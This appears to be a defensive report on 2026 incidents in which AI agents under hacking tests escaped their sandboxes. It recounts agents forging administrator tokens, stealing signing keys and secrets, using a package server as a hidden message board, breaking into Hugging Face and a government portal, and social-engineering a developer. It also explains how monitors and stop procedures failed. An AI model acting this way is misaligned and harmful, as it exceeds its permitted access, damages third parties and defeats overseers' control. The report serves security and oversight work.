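Recorded web traffic is one substitute for live internet access. An agent can search and read real pages without contacting anyone, but it can't use pages that nobody saved or that appeared later. It also can't log in, post anything or see how a live system responds. The recording may also contain the answers to the test. An agent found BrowseComp's data in OpenAI's saved pages, for example. Evaluators therefore have to search the recording for their own test material before using it.

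Simulated services, such as an imitation software registry or mail server, let the agent take actions as well as read information. With a simulated registry and working isolation, Irregular's test could have measured, without harming anyone, how well Mythos 5 can plant a malicious package. But simulations take effort to build and lack much of the variety of real systems, and models often recognise that they are simulations.

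A narrow allowlist gives the agent current, real software, but it prevents the agent from choosing other tools or setting up servers elsewhere, which is part of a real attacker's skill. It also leaves some risk to bystanders, because the agent still contacts real sites and any of them could turn out to forward requests.

When the goal is to measure the most a model can do, the evaluator can make up for many of these losses by giving the agent more help than an attacker would have. This could include a full set of tools, detailed documentation and ready-made servers inside the range. The score might then be too high, but overestimating a model's capability is safer than underestimating it when a vendor is deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

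Closed ranges don't work for every test. AISI had never before seen agents use social engineering on real people, and a range with no people in it would not have revealed this behaviour. But the developer the agents targeted had not agreed to take part. A study with volunteers could measure the same ability, although people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than a busy maintainer. When a test still needs the live internet, AISI now expects staff to justify the access instead of granting it by default.

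## Access controls that separate tests from customer systems

Network isolation limits which machines an agent can contact, while access controls determine what a service will do with a request it receives. Most cloud services decide this by checking the credential sent with the request, such as a password, a key or a token (a digital pass that a login system issues at sign-in). If the same credential works in both a test environment and a product system, it connects the two, even if the vendor has kept their networks separate.

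Egress rules still matter because an agent can't use a stolen credential if it can't reach the service that accepts it. But mail, storage and cloud management services often accept requests from anywhere on the internet, so an agent that finds even a narrow way out of the test environment can try every credential it has collected.

Two earlier intrusions at Microsoft, both by human attackers, show how this happens.

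### An old test tenant at Microsoft

Each organisation in Microsoft's cloud has at least one tenant, a separate area with its own users, applications and settings. In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard began attacking an old tenant that the company had used for testing. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the attackers tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. They got into one that had no multifactor authentication, a second check besides the password.

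They used that account to take over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They then created more applications and a new user account, which they used to approve those applications in the corporate environment. They used the old application to give the new ones the full_access_as_app role, which let them read employees' mailboxes.

SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024), an outside reconstruction, explains how an application can cross from one tenant to another. When someone in the corporate tenant approves an application registered in the test tenant, Microsoft's system creates a matching identity for it in the corporate tenant. Whoever controls the application in the test tenant can add a credential to it and sign in to the corporate tenant as the matching identity.

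The old application's permission to grant roles to other applications was decisive. A test application that could read only a test mailbox would have been of little use to the attackers.

In its first account, Microsoft (2024) said that the group had reached a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. It had no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems, AI systems or customer environments. A March update from Microsoft (2024) said that the attackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Some emails also contained secrets that Microsoft and its customers had shared with each other. A weak password in a test tenant had therefore put some customers at risk, even though Microsoft still had no evidence that the attackers had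 compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts.

Microsoft says its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up that tenant today. A vendor that tightens its rules for new test environments therefore also has to find the old ones.

### A consumer key that opened government mail

A login system uses a key to sign the tokens it issues. Other services check the signature and, if it is valid, usually accept the token without contacting the login system. Anyone who steals the key can forge a token for any account the key covers.

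In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group with reported ties to the Chinese government, used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to get into email accounts. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, found that the group had reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks together gave it access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, but it was selective about which accounts it entered.

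The key belonged to the login system for consumer accounts and should not have worked for an organisation's mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the flaw to 2018, when the company began publishing the details of consumer and enterprise keys in one shared list. Its software library for checking tokens confirmed that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system began using the shared list in 2022, and its developers wrongly assumed that the library checked both.

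The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that had been in use too long.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory, had mistakenly included the key. According to Microsoft, staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the attackers probably took it using an engineer's account.

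Microsoft corrected this account on 12 March 2024, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It still favoured the broader theory that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft realised its explanation was inaccurate soon after publishing it, but took about six months to correct it. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and could not tell the Board how or when the theft happened.

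Microsoft doesn't know how the key got out, so it can't be sure that it has closed that route. It has found and fixed the flaw that let the stolen key work on enterprise mail. That flaw is the more useful lesson for a vendor trying to separate tests from products, because a leaked test key can't open customer accounts if every product service rejects keys from the test environment.

### Eight controls and the routes they close

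The table matches eight access controls with the six routes by which a test could reach customers.

| Control | Routes it closes or narrows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud accounts and identity systems | Shared identities; private network links | An application or administrator has rights on both sides |
| Separate signing keys | Shared identities; vendor connections into customer accounts | A service checks the signature but not where the key belongs |
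| A short-lived credential for each run | Shared identities | The agent renews it, or turns it into a more powerful one |
| Secrets kept outside the sandbox | Shared identities; vendor connections into customer accounts | The agent misuses the service that holds the secrets |
| Temporary permissions | Shared identities | Automated accounts keep permanent rights, or the agent waits |
| Two-person approval | Open internet; private network links | The second person approves without checking, or someone bypasses the process |
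| Signed software packages | Release and software-package pipeline | The agent alters the code before signing, or steals the key |
| No customer data in tests | Customer data copied into tests | Data arrives unnoticed in logs, emails or crash dumps |

Access controls do little to stop an agent under test from reaching customer systems over the open internet. Two-person approval makes it less likely that someone opens a connection by mistake, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do once it is online.

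### Separate accounts, identities and keys

A cloud account groups machines, storage and networks under one set of administrators. If a vendor runs its tests in a separate account, an agent that gains full control of the test account has no automatic rights over the product account.

However, companies often let staff use one login for many accounts. If the test and product accounts trust the same identity system, an agent that takes over that system, or steals an administrator's login, can enter both. The vendor needs separate identity systems, or at least separate administrator logins that each work on only one side. It also has to look for applications and automated accounts with rights on both sides. Microsoft advises companies to review every highly privileged identity, especially those that nobody recognises or uses any more. Such a review could have found the old test application.

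Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and has retired some shared internal services. It says its training and evaluation work has typically run in sandboxes isolated from its production systems.

Separate signing keys work only if services enforce the separation. A vendor can test this by presenting a valid token from the test environment to every product service, each of which should refuse it. A similar test with a consumer token would have exposed the flaw in Microsoft's mail system.

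The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends several ways to limit the damage from a stolen key. A provider can replace keys automatically, perhaps every month, store them in isolated systems and use a different key for each customer. It can also record every token it issues and reject any that isn't in the record, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Google does this where it can, but the method doesn't work for outside companies' services that rely on a provider's logins. The Board says at least one major cloud provider already uses each recommended practice, so they are feasible at scale.

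### One credential for each run

When a test run starts, a service outside the sandbox can issue a credential that works only for that run and only for the services the task needs. It expires when the run ends. Because each run has its own credential, staff can trace each logged request to the run that made it and cancel one run's access without interrupting the others.

Suppose a campaign has 5,000 runs, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking its credential. If all the runs share one credential, it has a 99% chance of leaking. If each run has its own, about five will leak, but each leaked credential will expose only one run's permissions and will soon expire.

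According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator rights on the package server through a login that its sandboxes shared, even though that login gave only ordinary access to packages. On 26 June, an agent used the login to get a refresh token, which lets a user renew a login without signing in again. The agent sent this token to the server with a forged administrator token whose signature was invalid. The server should have refused the request, but a flaw caused it to return an administrator token with a valid signature. Within 22 minutes, agents had used their new rights to create two administrator accounts, which cancelling the shared login would not have removed.

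Separate credentials would have made it easier to identify the run responsible. They would not have fixed the flaw, and an agent might still have exploited it with its own login. If each credential had also given access only to its own storage area, the agents could not have used the server to share messages in the way they did.

Short token lifetimes also have limits, because an agent that steals a signing key can issue itself a new token whenever the last one expires. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the rebuilt server used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents used stolen key material to issue themselves new tokens, and when OpenAI cleaned up the next day, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A record of issued tokens, like Google's, could have exposed the forgery.

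A credential's permissions may matter more than how long it lasts. A credential valid for a day would have outlasted the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters. Narrow permissions stopped one GPT-5.6 agent. It stole temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine, but they let it read only that machine and the container it had entered, and Hugging Face's system refused its requests for stored secrets. A credential's permissions aren't narrow, however, if they can be used to fetch a more powerful credential. Another agent got further with a worker's token, which could read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access-management tool. That secret revealed about 54 further destinations.

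The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI has since given each research job its own identifier. The software that runs a model asks a central service called Control Room for permission before producing output. OpenAI can therefore withdraw a job's permission within 35 seconds instead of waiting for a credential to expire. If Control Room fails, the models subject to this check cannot produce output. The check controls only the use of the model, so a password that an agent has already sent elsewhere would still work.

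### Secrets outside the sandbox

An agent can't copy a credential that never enters its sandbox. A broker outside the sandbox, such as the proxy in the package-request example, adds the credential to the agent's requests. Anthropic now asks its external testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

An incident at Hugging Face shows the danger of keeping secrets next to untrusted data. An agent uploaded a dataset file that made one of Hugging Face's workers return a list of its own settings. Programs often store passwords in such settings, and this list included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. The agent obtained them before it had run any commands on the worker.

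An agent can misuse a broker without seeing its credential. If the credential allows deleting files and the broker doesn't check requests, the agent can delete files too. The agent may also be able to obtain the credential itself. OpenAI says that its agents captured some credentials through "bearer reflection", which presumably means getting a server to repeat a token it had received. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it.

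A broker should send each credential only to the service that needs it, limit the requests it forwards and remove credentials from the replies. It can also use tokens tied to a particular request or connection, which are useless if someone copies them. Customers of Amazon's cloud sign each request instead of sending a token, so someone who intercepts a request can only repeat it.

### Temporary permissions

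Under just-in-time access, staff have no privileged access by default. An administrator who needs to repair a product database requests access, gives a reason and has that access for an hour or two.

Suppose 50 administrators each need such access for two hours a week, at random times. With standing access, an agent always has 50 powerful logins to steal. With temporary access, there is about a 45% chance that at least one is active at any given moment. But over 34 hours, the length of the longest run in Anthropic's incidents, at least one would almost certainly become active. Temporary access therefore offers less protection against an agent that can wait than against one that happens to find a login.

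Anthropic's reduction of standing access was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, before the summer's incidents. The reduction covers automated accounts as well as people, which is important because automated accounts often need to run at all hours and their credentials sit on machines that an agent might reach.

Temporary access also doesn't control what happens to data afterwards. Microsoft had a just-in-time access policy for its production environment when it described the suspected loss of its signing key. If staff did move the key out in a crash dump, they could have done so during an approved session.

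### A second person for the riskiest changes

Dangerous changes, such as switching off a model's safeguards or opening egress from a sandbox, should require two-person approval, where the system refuses the change until a second authorised person agrees to it. The request should state which test needs the change and when the change should end. The system should then reverse it automatically at that time, because both people might forget to do so.

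In the worked attack tree, someone had a 2% chance per campaign of leaving egress open by mistake. If a second person caught half of these mistakes, that chance would fall to 1%, and the chance of a test reaching a customer would fall from 4% to 3%. The benefit would be smaller if both people relied on the same wrong diagram.

Approval also can't catch a change that nobody requests. Anthropic and Irregular both thought their test environments were offline, so no one would have asked to open them. And an attacker with enough privileges can grant the approval themselves. In the attack on Microsoft's test tenant, the intruders created the user account that approved their applications. A vendor therefore has to stop anyone who can request a change from creating or controlling an approver's account. It must also require approval for changes that programs make directly, since OpenAI's agents used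 stolen credentials to open new entry points in its cloud.

Two-person approval needs to be combined with protection against accidents. As of 31 August, Anthropic was building controls into its internal model service to guard against accidental use of weaker protections. It hasn't described how they work or whether they require a second person's approval. The model service is a sensible place for them, because an engineer who copies an old script or forgets a setting would still get the protected configuration. The controls would not have prevented the July incidents, because Anthropic had reduced the safeguards on purpose.

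According to The Insider, OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The review takes place before the job runs, but a safety case can rest on a false assumption, as one did at OpenAI in September when an agent reached the internet.

### Signed software packages

A vendor can have its release team sign each approved software package and set its product systems to reject anything without that team's signature. An agent that plants a package on a shared server then can't get it into the product, because it doesn't have the team's key.

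In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a container image on a package server. The server interpreted their request in two different ways, so it fetched the image from the agents' outside account but stored it under the genuine image's name. A machine that checked only the name would have accepted the substitute. Requiring the original maker's signature would have prevented that.

The check has to come before any other processing. In a later attack, the same server unpacked parts of a package before confirming that they were safe, which let the agents run their own commands on it.

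A signed package can still be harmful, because the signature shows only who approved it. If an agent changes the source code before the release team signs it, the team will vouch for the agent's version. Systems that automatically build and test proposed changes are especially risky because they may run unreviewed code. At Hugging Face, the agents' draft change triggered such a system, which ran their code and contacted an outside address. A vendor should therefore keep its signing key on a separate system that accepts only reviewed code.

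### Customer data and customer accounts

The simplest way to protect customer data is to leave it out of tests. Test designers can invent the customers, emails and support tickets for a realistic test. If they need a pattern from real data, staff outside the test can reproduce it in artificial records.

A rule against copying customer databases would not cover customer data in less obvious places. Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, for example, held customers' secrets. Error logs and crash dumps can contain whatever data a program was handling when it failed. Automated scanners can search for such material before it enters a test, but they miss some of it. In its March 2024 correction, Microsoft acknowledged that its tools for finding stray credentials had limitations.

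A vendor's connections into its customers' accounts need separate protection, because a test can contain no customer data and still hold a token that fetches it. For example, Microsoft's full_access_as_app role lets an application read mailboxes across an organisation without any employee's password. If a customer gave that role to an AI vendor's email assistant, anyone who controlled the assistant's credentials could read those mailboxes. Microsoft recommends removing the role from applications that no longer need it and limiting the others to specific mailboxes. The vendor can also keep its customers' tokens in a store that no test account can use, and protect each customer's tokens with a different key.

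### The cost in research speed

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of its security effort, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

OpenAI says securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its most capable models from running code in its research clusters. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements were also slowing model releases.

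Neither company reports the cost of access controls separately from that of new sandboxes, network changes and monitoring. Much of the expense probably came from rebuilding systems already in use. A vendor that gives tests their own accounts and keys from the start avoids most of that rebuilding.

Once set up, some access controls take more time to operate than others. A computer can issue a credential for every run in moments, so researchers may barely notice. Human approval is slower. If a vendor opens 100 temporary connections a year, and each approval takes 15 minutes of a reviewer's time and two hours of waiting, it loses 25 hours to review and up to 200 hours to waiting, which is reasonable for protecting customers. Requiring the same review for each of 5,000 runs would take 1,250 hours, and reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them. It makes more sense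 to approve the configuration once for the whole campaign and require a new approval if anything changes.

Staff may abandon a control that keeps interrupting their work. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after the manual process caused an outage. Two years later, Storm-0558 used one of the old keys to read the State Department's email.

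## Detecting and stopping a test that leaves its boundary

When an agent gets past a test's network and access controls, the harm it can do depends on how soon someone notices and stops it. In the 2026 incidents, that took from under three hours to about seven months.

### How long each incident ran

The last column gives the time from the first known activity until someone stopped it or, if the run had already ended, discovered it.

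| Incident | Began | Who noticed | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: takeover of the package server | 26 June | OpenAI's security monitoring, on 27 June and again on 5 July | The first alert did not stop the test. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, had rebuilt it by 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 8 July, when agents got back online | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI's security monitoring, on 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 11 days |
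| Anthropic: first three incidents | April (the earliest) | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts, on 24 July | The runs were already over | About 3 months |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | The run was already over | About 7 months |
| AISI: actions on the open internet | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert | 3 days |
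| OpenAI: questions sent to a chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, after about 15 minutes | Staff stopped the run by hand | Under 3 hours |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found the first three incidents by 24 July, though the evidence had been in its transcripts since April.

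All the alerts in June and July came from general security monitoring, which looks for odd traffic and logins across a whole network. AISI says its alert, about data leaving through Tor, did not come from monitoring built to watch the test. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found malicious code the agent had submitted to a public project, so they had little doubt that they should stop the test.

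### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it could connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

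When the server failed a week later, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. Two groups of colleagues had already seen the message board, but the leaders handling the response did not know about it or understand why it mattered.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, but it resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing, and they were soon back online. A vendor therefore needs a rule for restarting tests as well as one for stopping them. The voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published in October advise checking monitors, logs, permitted connections and shutdown mechanisms before restarting any agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In July, OpenAI would also have needed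 to attack the rebuilt server to look for flaws, because the agents got out through one that nobody had yet found.

The response on 19 July was faster, but OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC and responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read the 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. All of this happened more than two and a half hours after the alert, so stopping the tests within 30 minutes would probably have prevented it.

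OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found another saved version still in use.

### Why most alarms are false

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the permitted work looks like an attack. Incidents are also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations.

Suppose a vendor runs 10,000 simulations and one of them leaves its boundary. The vendor's monitor catches 95% of such runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it will raise 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

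0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

If one reviewer spends 20 minutes on each alarm, the whole batch takes about 34 hours, roughly half or more of the time Irregular usually has for an evaluation. The reviewer will also see about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and may start to assume that the next alarm is false.

If the monitor caught every real incident, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only to 1%. Reducing false alarms would raise that share much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 runs that had no incident, about half of its alarms would be real. For 90% to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 95,000.

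A monitor that evaluates each action separately has to be even more accurate. If each run has 1,000 actions, and each harmless action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of setting off an alarm, about 9.5% of harmless runs would produce at least one false alarm.

### Telling the monitor what the test allows

Irregular says monitoring has to account for each test's design. The test's designers could, for example, give the monitor a list of the target machines and the permitted actions. The monitor would then treat a scan of a target as routine but raise an alarm at the same scan of a package server. With such a list, OpenAI's responders could have seen on 27 June whether the scanned machines were related to the task.

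Network traffic can be a clearer signal than the agent's transcript. If a test is supposed to be offline, almost any successful outside connection is a real problem. So is almost any use of a canary, such as a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use. The October practices recommend canaries, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. Traffic is a much weaker signal when a test has open internet access, because outside connections are normal. That may be one reason AISI's agents were active for three days before their traffic looked unusual enough to trigger an alert.

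AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. OpenAI already does something similar in Codex, where a second model reviews commands that need extra permissions before they run. When OpenAI tried this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and does not say how many legitimate actions the reviewer would have flagged. That number largely determines whether the reviewer is usable in a hacking test, because blocking legitimate attacks would lower the tested model's score. A vendor could automatically block connections to any address that isn't on the target list and have a person review less clear-cut cases.

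OpenAI now also has models read its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It says this system, as deployed in August, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had improved its detection using what it learned from the incident. The monitoring also uses a lot of compute, as the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates. In October, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended its coverage, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

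### Who decides to stop, and how quickly

Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

This rule is sensible even when most alarms are false. If about one alarm in 100 is real and a pause would prevent the harm, pausing is worthwhile whenever a real incident would do more than about 100 times as much damage as a needless pause. Pausing one run for half an hour does very little damage. In the example above, a vendor that automatically paused every flagged run would interrupt only about 1% of all runs. Stopping a whole campaign is far more disruptive, so a person should decide, and may have to do so quickly if agents are sharing what they find, because the other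 runs could continue the attack.

OpenAI's incident on 20 September showed that a written rule may not be enough. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a person began reviewing an alert three minutes after it appeared. According to Business Standard, the run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert counted as severe, they should have paused the run within 30 minutes.

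Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitors had rated some of them less serious than expected. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it sought had counted as evidence that it had not left the test environment. Any contact with an outside service should count as a breach, whether or not the agent gets any information.

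Staff are less likely to hesitate if the vendor has named one person on each shift who can stop any test without asking the team that runs it. OpenAI is writing a protocol that sets out who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond. The National Law Review notes that the October practices recommend drills, which could reveal confusion about who can stop a test before a real incident does.

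A vendor needs a reliable way to stop a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the longest delay between the decision to stop and the end of the model's output at 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache that helps the system handle many permission checks. OpenAI built the checks into the software that runs its models because researchers' own code changes too often to hold them reliably.

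A 35-second halt would have saved little time in September if staff were still unsure whether to use it. Programs that a model has already started on other machines also keep running after the model is halted. In July, OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting the agents would have stopped them from issuing more commands, but the script could have stayed in place until Hugging Face removed it. The vendor therefore has to alert the owners of any systems the agent reached.

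### Telling those affected

Someone whose password an agent has taken remains exposed until they or the service cancel it, so a day's delay in telling them can matter. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by its first three incidents three days after finding the intrusions, except for one that it still had not reached when it published its account on 30 July. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

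Other warnings took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal without authorisation. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government after another 30 days, on 10 September. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data, but they could not have checked that before they knew about the intrusion.

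OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations and expects its review of past activity to take several months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives examples from two other vendors. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

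The piece also criticises the October practices for addressing the organisations that train, test or deploy agents but not those that the agents harm. The criticism is fair, although Mitiga could gain business from the harmed organisations. The practices ask vendors to share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. But a small company with a compromised database needs to know when the agent got in, which accounts it used, what it took and which passwords to change.

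Before a campaign starts, a vendor can decide who will send such notices and what they will contain. If an outside evaluator is involved, the vendor and evaluator also need to agree on how to share evidence. Irregular wants rules for sharing transcripts in place before an incident, since transcripts can contain sensitive material.

Vendors also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Those criteria are a poor way to decide whether to tell the site's owner, who would probably want to know either way, though they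 may be reasonable for deciding whether to make a public announcement.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for tracking and disclosing unauthorised behaviour by its models, along with six case reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these incidents, and called for broader laws that would make such incidents public whichever company was responsible.

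## What customers and regulators can require and check

A bank or hospital that buys from an AI vendor can't inspect the vendor's sandboxes and has to decide whether to trust them before anything goes wrong. It can ask for an auditor's certificate, question the vendor, write duties into the contract and limit the vendor's access to its own systems. Regulators can demand more, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers tests of unreleased models.

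### What certificates cover

Many companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Control 8.31 of the 2022 edition requires an organisation to separate and secure its development, test and production environments. This control is mainly meant to stop unfinished code or a tester's mistake from damaging the live service. A hacking test could run on a network separate from the vendor's products and still have an open internet connection. An auditor who checked only the separation would find nothing wrong, even though the separation would not protect outsiders' systems from the test.

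The vendor also chooses what the certificate covers. If the scope statement lists only the business products, the auditor has no reason to look at the research cluster. Customers should read both the scope statement and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor uses and its reasons for leaving any out.

A SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine a service provider's controls, is similarly limited, because it covers only the system that the provider's managers describe. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of months. The description should mention suppliers that help deliver the service, such as a cloud company, but the provider can leave those suppliers' controls out of the examination. An outside evaluator may not appear in the description at all, because the product would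 run without it. A clean report on Anthropic's products could therefore have left out Irregular and its test environments.

Auditors also usually work from samples. Suppose a vendor's engineers open 100 temporary connections in a year and forget to close two. An auditor who examines 25 of the connections at random has about a 44% chance of picking at least one of those two.

NIST's SP 800-161 is guidance on supply-chain risk, written mainly for US government agencies, and it doesn't lead to a certificate. It advises buyers to look beyond their direct suppliers, pass security requirements down through contracts and agree in advance how suppliers will report a compromise. A buyer could follow it and still miss an evaluator, because an evaluator receives the vendor's model instead of supplying a part for it. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group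 Coalition for Secure AI, counts the infrastructure and code for evaluating models as part of the supply chain, which gives customers a reason to ask about them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, with support from agencies in seven other countries. It advises buyers to assess a vendor's security and wider supply chain, ensure that direct and indirect suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them, and confirm which vendors can access their data. Its suggested questions about data and models concern dangers inside the product, such as poisoned training data or malware hidden in a model file. A buyer would need to add questions about what a vendor's model could do to others during a test.

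### Five questions for a vendor

In June 2026, Anthropic could have told a customer in good faith that its outside hacking tests had no internet access, since it was telling its own models the same thing. That would have been an assertion, whereas evidence is a record that would look different if the assertion were false, such as the results of trying to connect to the internet from every machine in the test.

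| Question | Assertion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does any login, key or application work in both test and product systems? | "Our environments are separate" | A list of identities with rights on both sides, and the results of trying test credentials on product services |
| Can a test reach the internet or the vendor's other networks? | "Our tests run offline" | Dated results of connection attempts and name lookups from every machine, including the targets |
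| Which outside evaluators test the models, and where? | "We use trusted partners" | Their names, the results of their isolation checks, and records showing when their access ended |
| When will the vendor tell us about an escape? | "We notify customers promptly" | A contract clause that sets a deadline and defines what starts it, and the results of a notification drill |
| Who can check the answers? | "We hold a certificate" | A written right to audit that names the research environment and the evaluators |

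A successful egress test shows only that particular attempts failed. Three attempts from OpenAI's rebuilt environment failed in July, two days before an agent got out. The customer should ask who made the attempts, how long they tried and what has changed since. A result from a capable agent that spent days trying to escape is much stronger evidence than one from a short script.

Vendors can reasonably withhold some details, because a full network diagram would help an attacker. An independent auditor could examine the diagram and give customers the findings, provided customers know which environments the audit covered.

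In a notice clause, the event that triggers notice matters as much as the deadline. By OpenAI's account, its July incident did not affect customer data, although agents had read 956 secrets in the company's research cloud. On that account, a clause that requires notice only when a breach affects the customer's own data would not have applied. A better clause would cover any unauthorised access by a test agent to a system outside the test, including the vendor's own systems. The notice period should start at the first credible sign of such access, because an investigation can take weeks.

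A customer needs to hear about an incident at a vendor soon enough to cancel the vendor's access. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so even a warning within 24 hours might come too late. US health privacy rules give a hospital's contractor up to 60 days to report a breach of patient data, so a hospital that wants to hear sooner has to put a shorter deadline in the contract.

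### Extra leverage for banks

A small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. EU banks have more leverage because a vendor that wants their business has to accept terms required by the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect the service.

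DORA's detailed rules allow several firms to share an audit, which makes it more affordable. They also bar firms from relying solely on certificates over time for critical services. A bank has to notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The bank therefore has a reason to demand fast notice from its vendor.

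These rights apply to the service the bank buys, so the contract should name the vendor's research cluster. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that the cluster isn't included. The strongest terms also don't apply to minor uses, such as drafting advertisements. EU financial regulators have called on firms to act quickly on cyber risks from advanced AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which gives banks another reason to press their vendors.

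### What customers can do themselves

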